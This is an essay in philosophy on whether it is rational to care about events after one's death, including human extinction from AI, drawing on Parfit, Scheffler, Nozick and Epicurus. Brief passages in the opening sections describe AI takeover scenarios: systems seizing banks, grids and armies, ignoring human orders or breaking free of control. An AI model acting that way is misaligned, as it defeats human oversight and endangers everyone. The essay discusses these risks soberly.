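# Caring about the future after one's own death when AI may end human life

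## What is the disagreement, and what must one know to follow it?

People care about many things that will happen only after they die. They make wills, plant slow-growing trees and worry about the climate their great-grandchildren will live in. Philosophers of death and of value ask whether this concern makes sense, and on what grounds. Advanced artificial intelligence makes the question sharper, because some people who build or study it think it may kill every human within their own lifetimes, and some of them still care what happens afterwards.

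In everyday conversation, the dispute starts when one person says they would like to live for a very long time and, failing that, would like thinking beings of some kind to carry on. A friend asks why they should care, since they will be dead by then. The usual reply is that the person cares now, while alive, about what happens later. The friend tends to find this unsatisfying, and may add that the concern is only a warm feeling.

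### Three questions that people run together

The disagreement is hard to follow partly because "you will be dead" can be an objection to several different claims. For example, a woman of seventy might plant an oak wood that will take 150 years to mature.

The woman's case raises three separate questions. The first is whether she is rational to care about the wood, or is making a mistake now when she gives up a weekend, or her savings, for trees she will never see full-grown. The second is whether later events can be good or bad for her once she is dead. If a developer fells the wood ten years after her funeral, has something bad happened to her, or only to the people who used to walk there? The third is whether the grown wood, with people enjoying it, would be a good thing regardless of who cares about it. It might be, even if she had planted the trees for a bet and never thought of them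 again.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may think that nothing can harm the dead and still see no mistake in the planting, since the woman wants the wood to flourish for the walkers, who can enjoy it whether or not she is there. Someone else may think that events after a death can harm the person who died, yet see little value in what that person wanted. If a vain man leaves money for a colossal statue of himself and his heirs spend it on a hospital, they may have wronged him and improved the world. A defender of the self-interest theory, on which people have most reason to do what makes their own lives go best, could believe that the far future has enormous value but deny that this gives any particular person a reason to care.

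The friend's objection, "It won't matter to you", is persuasive partly because "matter" is ambiguous. The objection may mean that the dead have no feelings about anything, which hardly anyone in this debate disputes. It may also mean that a living person has no reason to care now, which does not follow from the first claim without a further premise. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2024), whose work on attitudes to the time after one's death is central to this subject, treats valuing a thing, caring about it and its being important to us as related concepts that differ in some respects.

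The word "rational" needs similar care. The hopeful person in the everyday dispute only has to show that their concern involves no error. They can do that without making the much stronger claim that reason or morality *requires* everyone to share it.

### Extinction, takeover and the value of future lives

*Extinction* means the death of every human being, with no descendants left. If a virus killed all but a few hundred islanders, and their children repopulated the Earth, that would be a horror of unprecedented size but not extinction.

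An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. A world dictatorship that kept billions of people in misery and that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even though people survived.

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. For example, systems built to manage a company's data centres might gain control of the world's banks, power grids and armies, and from then on ignore every human order. This would be a takeover whether they killed everyone or let some or all people live. AI could also lead to human extinction without a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A sect that used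 an AI model to design a lethal pathogen could end the species even if the model followed its instructions.

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A government might have to choose between saving a thousand lives this year and slightly lowering the chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity in the next century. In that choice, a longtermist would give heavy weight to the generations who would live only if humanity survived. *Strong* longtermism adds that in the choices that matter most, effects on the long-run future are the most important consideration. Someone who accepts neither version can still hope that thinking beings will continue to exist.

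How great a loss extinction would be depends partly on whether it is a loss when people never come to exist. On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes are better or worse only through what they do to particular people. If a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, there is no child to lose anything, so on this view their decision does not make the world worse in that respect. On an *impersonal view*, an outcome can be better because it contains more good lives, even if no one would otherwise have been worse off, so the world with the child may be better. Both views can count the deaths of some eight billion people as a terrible loss, but they differ on whether it is also a loss that later generations would never be born. In arguments about how fast to develop AI, some writers use a narrower person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist.

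### What "expecting AI to end human life" can mean

AI researchers often express their fears as a *P(doom)*, their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, think AI is nearly certain to end human life. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, summarises its forecast that if companies continue on their present path, one of their systems will break free of human control and consume the Earth's resources, killing all organic life. Yudkowsky had already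 told a reporter, when they first met, that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill the reporter, according to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile in The New York Times.

Warnings from inside the companies reached a much larger public a year later. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He had spent three years doing research there and at its main rival, OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were caught in a race to build the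 technology first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) sets out this reasoning and the replies of two colleagues who stayed.

One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That estimate is Hubinger's; in the announcement, Coxon discussed what could happen and what his colleagues believed. Maxwell notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) that Hubinger considers the current risks low, so his worry is about future systems. The other colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human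 extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some critics took all this for salesmanship, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Coxon denied any such motive. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

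Other well-known figures have given estimates all along the scale, several of which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", not further defined | Axios, September 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter he was talking to | The New York Times, September 2025, recalling an earlier meeting |
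| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios, September 2026, from a 2025 interview |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | Axios, September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Axios, September 2026 |
| Typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey | 5% | extinction or a similarly severe outcome | Nolan, September 2026 |
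| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and company founder | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom" | Axios, September 2026 |

Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about the size of the risk, both call any such number a wild guess.

The rows do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's 25 percent could include disasters that most people survive. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, also described an outcome that may fall short of extinction when he joined the company's board in September 2026. He expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die". Whether some people survive matters greatly to anyone who hopes humanity will go on. Estimates are higher for events well short of extinction. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey run in May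 and June 2026, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) judged a major harmful event driven by AI more likely than not by 2050.

Estimates of the risk also depend on their conditions and time limits. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "if", which makes its claim conditional. Someone who gave a 95 percent chance of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, but only a 50 percent chance that anyone will, would put the risk by that route at 0.95 × 0.5, or about 48 percent. Similarly, a ten-year estimate leaves out any risk after those ten years. If the risk were 10 percent per decade for five decades, the chance of getting through all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The constant rate is an assumption to simplify the arithmetic, not Hubinger's forecast.

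"She expects AI to end human life" can describe people in quite different situations. Someone who is nearly certain of it has almost no hope of a long human future, unless she is certain only that it will happen under a condition people could still prevent. Someone who puts the probability at 60 percent still sees a 40 percent chance that it won't happen, so most plans for posterity keep some of their point. "Expects" is hardly the right word for someone at 10 percent, who thinks humanity will probably survive AI but worries about extinction as one might worry about an operation with a one-in-ten death rate.

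A person can also know that everyone might die and still fail to make that morally real to themselves. Mudd's essay *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (September 2026) draws here on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima of a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine. Somebody who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent may therefore go on saving for retirement as before, and this is not enough to show that they don't believe the number or don't care.

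### Two ways of missing the future

The friend's "you will be dead" also covers two different cases: dying before AI ends human life, and being killed by AI. In one scenario, Anna dies of heart disease in 2050, and in 2090 AI kills everyone then alive. In another, AI kills everyone in 2035, including Ben, who is forty.

The catastrophe of 2090 does not shorten Anna's life. If it is bad for her at all, then either events can harm people who are already dead, or the prospect of it harmed her while she was alive. She also leaves behind people who, for forty years, can carry out her will, remember her and walk in any wood she planted. Nearly all the familiar examples of sensible concern for what happens after a death depend on such survivors.

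Ben loses the decades he would otherwise have had, so he has a self-interested reason to want the catastrophe prevented, even if he cares for no one else and even if nothing can harm the dead. His wish to prevent it therefore reveals little about whether he cares about the future for its own sake. A better test would be what he would give up to prevent an extinction due a century after his natural death. No humans survive the catastrophe of 2035, so if he cares about what follows it, he must care about something else, such as animals, the AI systems themselves or life elsewhere in the universe.

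Most people who worry about AI do not know which of these positions they are in. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure for the next ten years should see at least a one-in-ten chance of ending as Ben does. Otherwise, they may well die as Anna does, of something ordinary, before humanity's fate is settled. The odds also depend on age. A catastrophe in 2050 would probably come after the death of a woman who is eighty today, but in the middle of her grandson's life.

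## Is it rational to care about a future one will not experience?

Neither Anna, who dies before AI ends human life, nor Ben, whom AI kills, will experience anything that happens afterwards. The sceptical friend takes this to show that nothing after their deaths can matter to them while they are alive. Written out as one person's reasoning, the argument is:

1. Only my own experiences can matter to me. Anything else matters to me only if it affects them.
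2. I will have no experiences after I die.
3. So nothing that happens after I die can matter to me now.

An event after my death comes too late to affect any of my experiences, so the conclusion follows if the premises are true. The second premise is not in dispute, so the argument depends on the first, *experientialism*, the view that only a person's own experiences can matter to them.

Experientialism, the view that only what people experience can matter to them, applies to events during their lives as well as after their deaths. If it is true, it cannot matter to a father whether his daughter overseas is happy, only whether he will hear that she is. Likewise, a woman whose husband deceives her for forty years without her ever finding out has lost nothing that could matter to her. People who find these conclusions absurd cannot accept experientialism only for events after death.

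The word "can" makes the premise ambiguous. It might mean that people are psychologically unable to care about anything except their own experiences, or that they do care about other things but are mistaken to do so. People's choices are good evidence about the psychological claim, but the claim that they are mistaken needs a separate argument.

### What people choose when they will never know

A man pays £30 a month for life insurance, which will pay out only when he is dead. An experientialist would say that he is paying for peace of mind. But suppose a hypnotist offers him the same peace of mind for £5 a month, by convincing him that his family is provided for while leaving them with nothing. Few parents would accept the offer. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, similarly describes wills and bequests as attempts to extend one's agency beyond death to help sustain the people and things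 that matter to one.

The best-known test of experientialism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines scientists who can stimulate a person's brain so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while they are actually floating in a tank. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and once inside they do not know they are in the tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. If only experiences mattered, it would be hard to see why anyone should refuse to plug in for life.

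Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug into the experience machine. He suggests that people want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or any other particular sort. And many want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans could construct. Nozick then imagines a "result machine", which would bring about in the world whatever results a person would have produced. It might satisfy someone who wanted only for an oak wood to exist, but not someone who wanted to have planted it.

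Ethics textbooks used to treat the experience machine as a decisive refutation of hedonism, the theory that pleasure and pain alone determine how well a person's life goes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, experimental work in the 2010s successfully questioned how compelling the example is. The example might mislead because a person could refuse to enter the machine out of distrust of its operators, or out of attachment to the life they already have, whatever it is like. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also doubts the conventional view that the example refutes hedonism but poses no problem for theories on which a good life consists in getting what one wants.

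These disputes are mostly about well-being, but the sceptic's premise is about what can matter to a person. *In Defense of Happiness*, a paper that defends hedonism, uses "experientialism" for the doctrine about well-being that critics reject by appeal to the experience machine. A hedonist about well-being can consistently care about things other than his own well-being. A soldier may believe that only pleasure and pain make his own life better or worse, and still throw himself on a grenade because he cares more about his friends. So even if hedonists are right about well-being, the sceptic still has to show that nothing else can matter to anyone.

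A cleaner test, which doesn't require anyone to enter a tank, is to imagine a woman who must press one of two buttons. If she presses green, her sister will live happily but never be heard from again, and the woman will believe her sister is dead. If she presses red, her sister will die painlessly tonight, and the woman will receive cheerful letters forged in her sister's name for the rest of her life. Either way, she will immediately forget the choice. Red gives her better experiences because it spares her grief. If she presses green, something other than her own experiences matters to her.

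An experientialist might object that she presses green to avoid a few seconds of guilt before she forgets. But if the green button also gave an electric shock painful enough to outweigh that guilt, many people would surely still press it. She would also have nothing to feel guilty about unless her sister's life already mattered to her.

The buttons can also have effects after the woman's death. Suppose that red pays her ten pounds and, a century after she dies, poisons a town's water supply, while green does nothing. She will again forget at once. On the experientialist view, she should take the ten pounds, because nothing that happens after her death can offset her gain.

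A more sophisticated sceptic replies that the woman is comparing two pictures in her head, not two futures, and that she is moved by how each picture makes her feel now. That may be a fair description of how she decides, but it does not follow that her decision is about her feelings. A doctor may have only a thermometer reading to go on, but she still wants to bring down the patient's fever. If the sceptic's reasoning worked, it would also show that nobody has beliefs about mountains, since every belief is in somebody's head.

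### Bob and the warm feeling

In an online discussion of the everyday dispute, one participant offered to play a sceptic called Bob. Bob does not intend to have children and thinks that people who want them are mistaken, but he grants that a will is a sensible tool for anyone who has committed to having them. He wants to maximise his own utility, roughly how well things go by his own standards. He admits that certain actions give him "warm fuzzies", but he knows that his brain is full of biases, so he does not trust that feeling as a guide to what is good for him. Bob therefore accepts that people act for the sake of a future they will not see, but he thinks they do it in exchange for a warm feeling.

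The participant who played him also voiced this suspicion out of character, guessing that people who say they care about what happens after their death do so only to advance some other goal. Another participant asked how that could work, since nothing that happens after a death can cause anything before it. The warm feeling comes from the *belief* that things will go well, and a false belief would produce it just as well.

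The participants then discussed an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. Bob's creator said that if such a machine were mortal, it would want the number to keep rising after its own end, because paperclips are what it cares about. The other participant answered that this was already caring directly about what happens after one's death. Both remarks have some merit. The machine wants paperclips whenever they exist, including after its end, but has no special interest in that period. Similarly, the woman who plants an oak wood wants people to enjoy it, and most of those who do will be alive after she is dead, but she need not have any special attachment to that time.

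Bob confuses the object of her desire with the satisfaction it brings. She wants a wood with people in it, and she feels satisfaction when she thinks that she will get it. In 1989, Nozick described a man who is delighted with his life because he does not know that his critics snicker at his work, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. The man wants to actually be loved, and he feels pleasure only because he thinks he is. Scheffler makes the corresponding point about distress. Suppose that the thought of a disaster after my death upsets me. My distress is one of my experiences, but I would have nothing to be distressed about if the disaster itself did not matter to me.

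Sometimes a person can expect no satisfaction from getting what they want. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her life's ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade. If she succeeds, he will not be pleased, because he won't hear about it.

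The example of the stranger on the train also helps answer another version of the sceptic's thought, that when the future comes I will no longer want anything. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on lasting. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want this only if I still feel like swimming then. My desire that the stranger succeed is not conditional in this way, and neither is Parfit's own strong desire that Venice never be destroyed. Someone who believes that death is the end expects none of their desires to outlast it, so if they still want Venice to survive them, that desire cannot be conditional on their continuing to have it.

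Bob might say that natural selection built people to feel good about leaving something behind. That may be true, but Scheffler, discussing the wish for descendants, argues that an evolutionary explanation of a desire does not show that the desire isn't genuine, just as an evolutionary explanation of parental love does not show that it isn't really love.

None of this shows that Bob is wrong about his own concerns. He may press the red button and pocket the ten pounds. If he has no interest in anything beyond his own experiences, nobody can change his mind by appealing to an interest he lacks. One participant made roughly this point, saying that the dispute came down to a choice of terminal goals, the things people want for their own sake, and that with those fixed there was nothing left to discuss. But Bob can no longer claim that everyone else secretly wants what he wants. His position is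 also more demanding than it sounds, because someone who says "I'll be dead, so who cares?" but would be sickened by the thought of poisoning the town is not an egoist of Bob's kind.

### What would make the concern a mistake

Bob could also limit himself to the claim about reasons, accepting that other people care about a future they will not experience but saying that it is irrational of them. To judge that, we need an account of what makes a concern irrational.

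The most permissive account goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that reason deals only with whether beliefs are true or false. Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. He did allow that we can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. Later philosophers who broadly share this approach also criticise people whose preferences are incoherent or who choose bad means to their ends.

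The woman planting oaks could fail this test in several ways. Her concern might depend on believing that she will watch the walkers from heaven, which the Humean would call a fault only if the belief were false. She might prefer oak to beech, beech to pine and pine to oak. Or she might plant the trees in a marsh where they cannot grow, though her mistake would then be about where to plant, and wanting a wood would still be reasonable. Caring about the wood does not in itself involve any of these faults. The friend who says "You will be dead by then" corrects no false belief of hers, since she chose a tree that takes 150 years to mature.

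If someone were nearly certain that AI would soon kill everyone, that would change what she could sensibly do. If she still planted oaks for people to walk among in the 2170s, a Humean could fairly object that this was a poor means to her end, since she expected no one to be alive then. She would still make no mistake in wishing that there would be people to walk there.

Parfit describes a somewhat stricter theory, on which people have most reason to do what they *would* want if they knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. A concern that would vanish under those conditions gives a person no reason to act. Perhaps some people would lose interest in posterity if they thought hard about how little it will resemble them. But they already know that they will not be there, and have usually thought about it, so that fact is unlikely to end their concern.

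Such tests count almost any preference as rational. A man who knew all the facts and calmly preferred the end of the world to a scratched finger would pass. If caring about the future is rational only in this sense, passing them does little to support the hopeful person's view. Parfit thinks that some desires are irrational in themselves. His clearest example is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, pain or himself. His pattern of concern is irrational because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

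Another example is Within-a-Mile-Altruism. A man gives generously to victims of fire or flood who live less than a mile from his home, but would do nothing for the same people if they lived a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit finds nothing irrational in caring more about one's own community, but he objects to drawing an arbitrary line between cases that differ only in position.

Some sceptics already care about suffering they will never experience, which makes it harder for them to dismiss suffering after their death. A woman might give generously to relieve suffering in countries she will never visit, without ever learning what her money does, yet care nothing about suffering that begins a minute after her own death. She seems rather like the man who cares only about suffering within a mile of him. She could reply that her death is not an arbitrary line because it ends her ability to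 experience anything, but she was never going to experience the suffering abroad either. She might instead say that her death ends her power to help. That is true, but it gives her no reason to ignore later suffering that she can prevent today.

This objection does not apply to Bob, because he does not care about any strangers and so does not distinguish between them. Parfit says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational.

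On this approach, a desire is irrational in itself only if its object is in no respect worth wanting, so a desire needs very little to avoid being irrational. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and Parfit calls this an excellent whim. Wanting people to be alive and enjoying a wood in 150 years is much easier to defend.

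Some philosophers go further and hold that reason *requires* certain concerns. If it requires us to care about the needs of others, then a person has a reason to help someone in need whether or not they want to. On that view, Bob lacks a concern that reason requires. Parfit notes that the question is controversial and leaves it open at this point.

### Favouring oneself but not the present

A defender of the self-interest theory has a different objection to the woman with the oaks. On this theory, people act irrationally when they do what they believe will be worse for themselves. If she spends her savings on trees and has a colder, poorer old age as a result, she has acted irrationally, unless what happens to the wood after her death can affect how well her life went.

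Parfit tests the theory with a case he calls My Heroic Death, in which he chooses to die painfully to save several other people. Had he let them die, he would not have felt haunted by remorse, and the rest of his life would have been well worth living, so his choice was worse for him. He knew all this, was thinking clearly, and wanted most of all to save them. A self-interest theorist has to call the act irrational. Parfit finds it much more natural to say that caring more about several other lives than about one's own is no less rational than the reverse. He thinks the same is true of wanting to write a masterpiece or make a fundamental discovery.

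Parfit favours a rival account, the *present-aim theory*. In its simplest form, it holds that each person has most reason to do what would best fulfil their present desires, including their projects, intentions and other aims. Parfit defends the critical form, in which irrational desires do not count and reason may require other desires. This is a theoretical version of the usual reply to the sceptical friend, that the person cares about the future now.

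The present-aim theory starts from what a person cares about now, which may include the next fifty years of their life or the century after their death. Despite its name, it does not imply that only the present moment counts. Parfit illustrates the difference by imagining being in agony that will stop for ever if he endures it for one more minute. He can stop it at once by pressing a button, but it will then return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. Someone who cared only about the quality of his present state of mind would press the button, which is absurd.

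One argument against the self-interest theory comes from a remark by Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century moral philosopher. Under the theory, a person should care equally about all times in their own life, but need not care equally about all people. An egoist who is told to give up some happiness for a stranger's greater happiness will ask why he should. But someone could equally ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in thirty years.

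| View | May I give special weight to myself? | May I give special weight to what I want or value now? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | No | No |
| Self-interest theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim theory | Yes | Yes |

Self-interest theorists are therefore open to attack from both impartial moralists and present-aim theorists. Against the moralist, they argue that the question is what it is rational for *me* to do, so I may take my own point of view. The present-aim theorist can reply that the question is what it is rational for me to do *now*, so I may take my present point of view. If self-interest theorists answer that it cannot matter *when* a person has a desire, the moralist can reply that it likewise cannot matter *whose* desire it is. Parfit concludes that a theory should treat "I" and "now" alike.

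One reply is to insist that concern for one's own interests is supremely rational, and that reason requires it to be everyone's strongest desire. This reply does not rely on neutrality about time, but it is very close to the claim in dispute, and anyone who gives it must say that the man who died for the others made a mistake.

Another reply is that reasons extend over time. Next year I will have reasons to fulfil the desires I have then, so I have those reasons already. Parfit answers with Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If reasons extended over time, he would have to give equal weight now to values he thinks worthless. He would have to avoid signing a petition he believes in if it might seriously embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. That seems wrong, at least for desires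 that rest on a person's values.

Sidgwick himself suggested what may be the best reply. Common sense holds that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental". The distinction between my life today and my life next year may not be nearly so deep. If so, a theorist has some basis for treating persons and times differently, and the mixed structure looks less arbitrary. Parfit accepts that particular times do not resemble particular people, and says that the likeness between "I" and "now" is only formal. Later in the book he defends a controversial view of personal identity, closer to Hume's, on which the unity of a life is not so deep. Even on the common-sense view, showing that I may favour my own life does not show that I must always do so. The self-interest theorist needs the stronger conclusion to show that the woman with the oaks is irrational.

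Parfit admits that his argument from cases like the heroic death is not decisive, because he has not proved that other concerns are as rational as self-interest. Still, both rival views can support a person who cares about the future. If impartial benevolence is right, that person and Bob both have reason to care about other people's happiness. If the present-aim theory is right, the person has reason to act on their concern if it isn't irrational, while Bob may have no such reason. The theory alone does not determine which desires are irrational. *Parfit's P* points out that Parfit rejects some versions of the critical present-aim theory but leaves several open.

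### Is it only sentiment?

Critics often make a milder charge than irrationality, that the concern is silly or sentimental. Scheffler considers this charge as it applies to two common wishes: that some of the people we love will outlive us, and that they will remember us for a while. A critic may object that death is just as final for those who are remembered, and that anyone who remembers us will die soon enough too. Scheffler replies that this objection seems to depend on experientialism. People who have these wishes don't imagine that being remembered is a way of surviving. They see the future more as a party they had to leave early than as a gathering of strangers. He writes that "the basis for criticism is obscure" if they make no error of reasoning and rely on no false belief.

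This claim is limited. Scheffler says his aim is not to show that the attitudes are rational, and he uses "we" only for himself and whoever else shares them, so he is not accusing Bob of a defect. The two conditions he names may also not be enough to make an attitude rational. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays has no false belief either, yet Parfit considers him irrational. A defence of the concern should add that it draws no arbitrary line and that its object is worth wanting.

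Concern for the future may be sentimental in one person and not in another. Some donors picture grateful descendants who remember them and share their tastes. A Humean would ask whether such a donor would still care after learning that people in 2200 will probably find her views quaint or repellent, if they think of her at all. If she would lose interest, her concern rests on a flattering falsehood, but if she would still wish them well, it is not sentimental.

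Self-interest theorists might call a concern sentimental when it does a person more harm than good. That definition would make the man who dies for several strangers sentimental too, which is not what the word normally means.

On the critical present-aim theory, whether it is rational to care about such a future depends on what exactly the person wants. Parfit imagines someone whose two strongest desires, for fifty years, are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Wanting to be a saviour may be somewhat vain, but it is hardly irrational. His desire that Venice be saved is not about himself. One can often tell which desire is stronger by offering to save the city without his help.

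If reason requires people to care about the needs of others, it does so regardless of how they feel about those needs. A person who felt nothing at the thought of the poisoned town would still have a reason not to press the red button. But that reason comes from the people who will be alive to drink the water, so it does not yet show that anything would be lost if there were no town and no people.

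## Can anything that happens after a death be good or bad for the person who died?

The people who would drink the poisoned water are alive when it reaches them, but Anna dies forty years before AI kills everyone, and it is hard to see how the catastrophe could be bad for *her*. The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) would have said that it could not be. He would also have said that Ben, whom AI kills at forty, suffers no misfortune in losing his life.

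### Epicurus, Lucretius and the deprivation account

Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that good and bad require awareness, and that death ends all awareness. Death has not arrived while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has, so he concluded that it does not concern either the living or the dead. He also thought it foolish to dread death, since something that causes no distress when it comes gives no reason for distress in advance. His argument applies to being dead, not to dying, which can hurt.

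The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added a comparison with the time before birth. He and his readers had felt nothing when Carthage went to war with Rome and the whole world shook, because they did not yet exist. After death, he wrote, nothing can affect us either, even if the earth mixes with the sea and the sea with the sky. He called the ages before our birth a mirror of the time after our death, and argued that nobody finds those ages gloomy.

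Nagel (1970), in *Death*, agreed that being dead is not an unpleasant condition. Nobody thinks death has been worse for Shakespeare than for Proust because Shakespeare has been dead longer. Nagel held that if death is bad, it is because it takes away the life the person would otherwise have had. Philosophers call this the *deprivation account*.

Epicurus assumed that something can be bad for us only by giving us bad experiences. Nagel's counterexample is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he does not mind his condition. Most people would still think he has suffered a terrible misfortune, because of the life he could have been leading.

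The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) sets out the account as a comparison between whole lives:

*value of an event for a person = how well her whole life goes with the event − how well it would have gone without it*

In the encyclopedia's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25. She would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five years of suffering. Her death is bad for her because the good years she loses outweigh the bad ones she avoids. If those 25 years would have been miserable, the same death could have been good for her. Ben's death is bad for him if the decades he loses would have been worth living, even when AI kills him in his sleep.

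Nagel also answered Lucretius. He argued that a man would have lived through the time after his death if he had not died then, but that he could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been someone else. This depends on a disputed claim about what makes a person who they are. A person born from an embryo that was frozen for decades could surely have been born much earlier if the clinic had thawed it sooner. A less risky reply is that people need future time to carry out their plans. A woman halfway through writing a book needs more years ahead of her to finish it, and being born earlier would not give her those.

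### Why harm after death is a further claim

Nothing that happens after a person's death can shorten her life, so the deprivation account does not show that later events can harm her. A hedonist can consistently say that death harms her by depriving her of decades of pleasure and that nothing afterwards can harm her.

The main argument for *posthumous harm*, harm to a person from events after their death, starts with harms that the living never notice. Nagel gives the example of a man whose friends secretly betray and ridicule him, which is much like Nozick's deluded husband. If this is a misfortune for the man even though he never finds out, it is not obvious why events after a person's death can't harm them just because the dead can't find out either. Nagel concluded that someone who breaks a deathbed promise injures the dead man, and that for certain purposes we can regard time as "just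 another type of distance".

This argument has a gap, because the betrayed man exists while his friends are mocking him, and a dead man does not. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, calls this the Problem of the Missing Subject. It seems impossible for something to be bad for a person, in itself, at a time when that person does not exist. But the person need not exist when the *cause* of a harm occurs. A company that dumps toxic waste may harm a child who is born nearby two years later.

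In 1984 the philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg both argued that the victim of a harm after death is the person who was once alive. Pitcher wrote that the dead, "if they exist at all, are so much dust" (quoted in Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her*). He distinguished this *post-mortem* person from the *ante-mortem* person, the person as she was when alive. Some of her interests were in what would happen after her death, and later events can defeat those interests. Feinberg had suggested in the 1970s that the interests themselves were the true subjects of harm, but he later gave this up because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

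### One lost cure and three kinds of theory

Suppose Clara, a biochemist, spends forty years developing a cure for a fatal childhood disease. She dies believing the cure will soon reach patients. A year later, a fire destroys the only samples and all her notes, and nobody can reconstruct her method. The fire is bad for the children she would have saved. Whether it is also bad for Clara depends on what makes a life go well for the person who lives it.

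On hedonism, the fire is not bad for Clara. If the pleasures of her life outweigh its pains by 100 units, they do so with or without the fire, so the fire makes her life no worse. A hedonist would say the same if the fire had happened while she was alive and her colleagues had hidden it from her. The philosopher Fred Feldman has described an impure form of hedonism on which the value of a pleasure depends partly on whether the thing one takes pleasure in is true. On that view the fire does make Clara's life worse, because for years she took pleasure in the thought that children would recover, and they never will.

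Desire theories hold that it is good for people to get what they want and bad for them not to. People get what they want if it happens, even if they never hear of it. The simplest version counts every desire, so the fire is bad for Clara because she wanted the cure to reach patients. Parfit, in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, objects that this version counts far too many desires. In his example, which is much like the stranger on the train, he strongly wants a man with an apparently fatal disease to be cured, and never learns that the man recovers. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better.

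Parfit's alternative, the *success theory*, counts only desires about one's own life. He illustrates it with a parent in exile who can never get news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for the parent on the success theory, however much he wanted the child to live. But if the children's lives go wrong partly because of mistakes he made in raising them, his own life has gone worse, because he wanted above all to be a successful parent and has failed. Parfit argues that it cannot make a difference if the children's lives go badly only after the parent has died, because death only ensures that he will never know, and in exile he would never have known anyway.

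Clara presumably wanted children to stop dying of the disease, which is a desire about the children, and wanted her life's work to succeed, which is a desire about her own life. Only the second desire counts on the success theory. If another laboratory found an equally good cure a month after the fire, the children would be saved, but the fire would still have made Clara's life worse. Unlike Parfit's parent, she made no mistakes, but she wanted to have produced a cure that worked in the world, not just to have tried hard.

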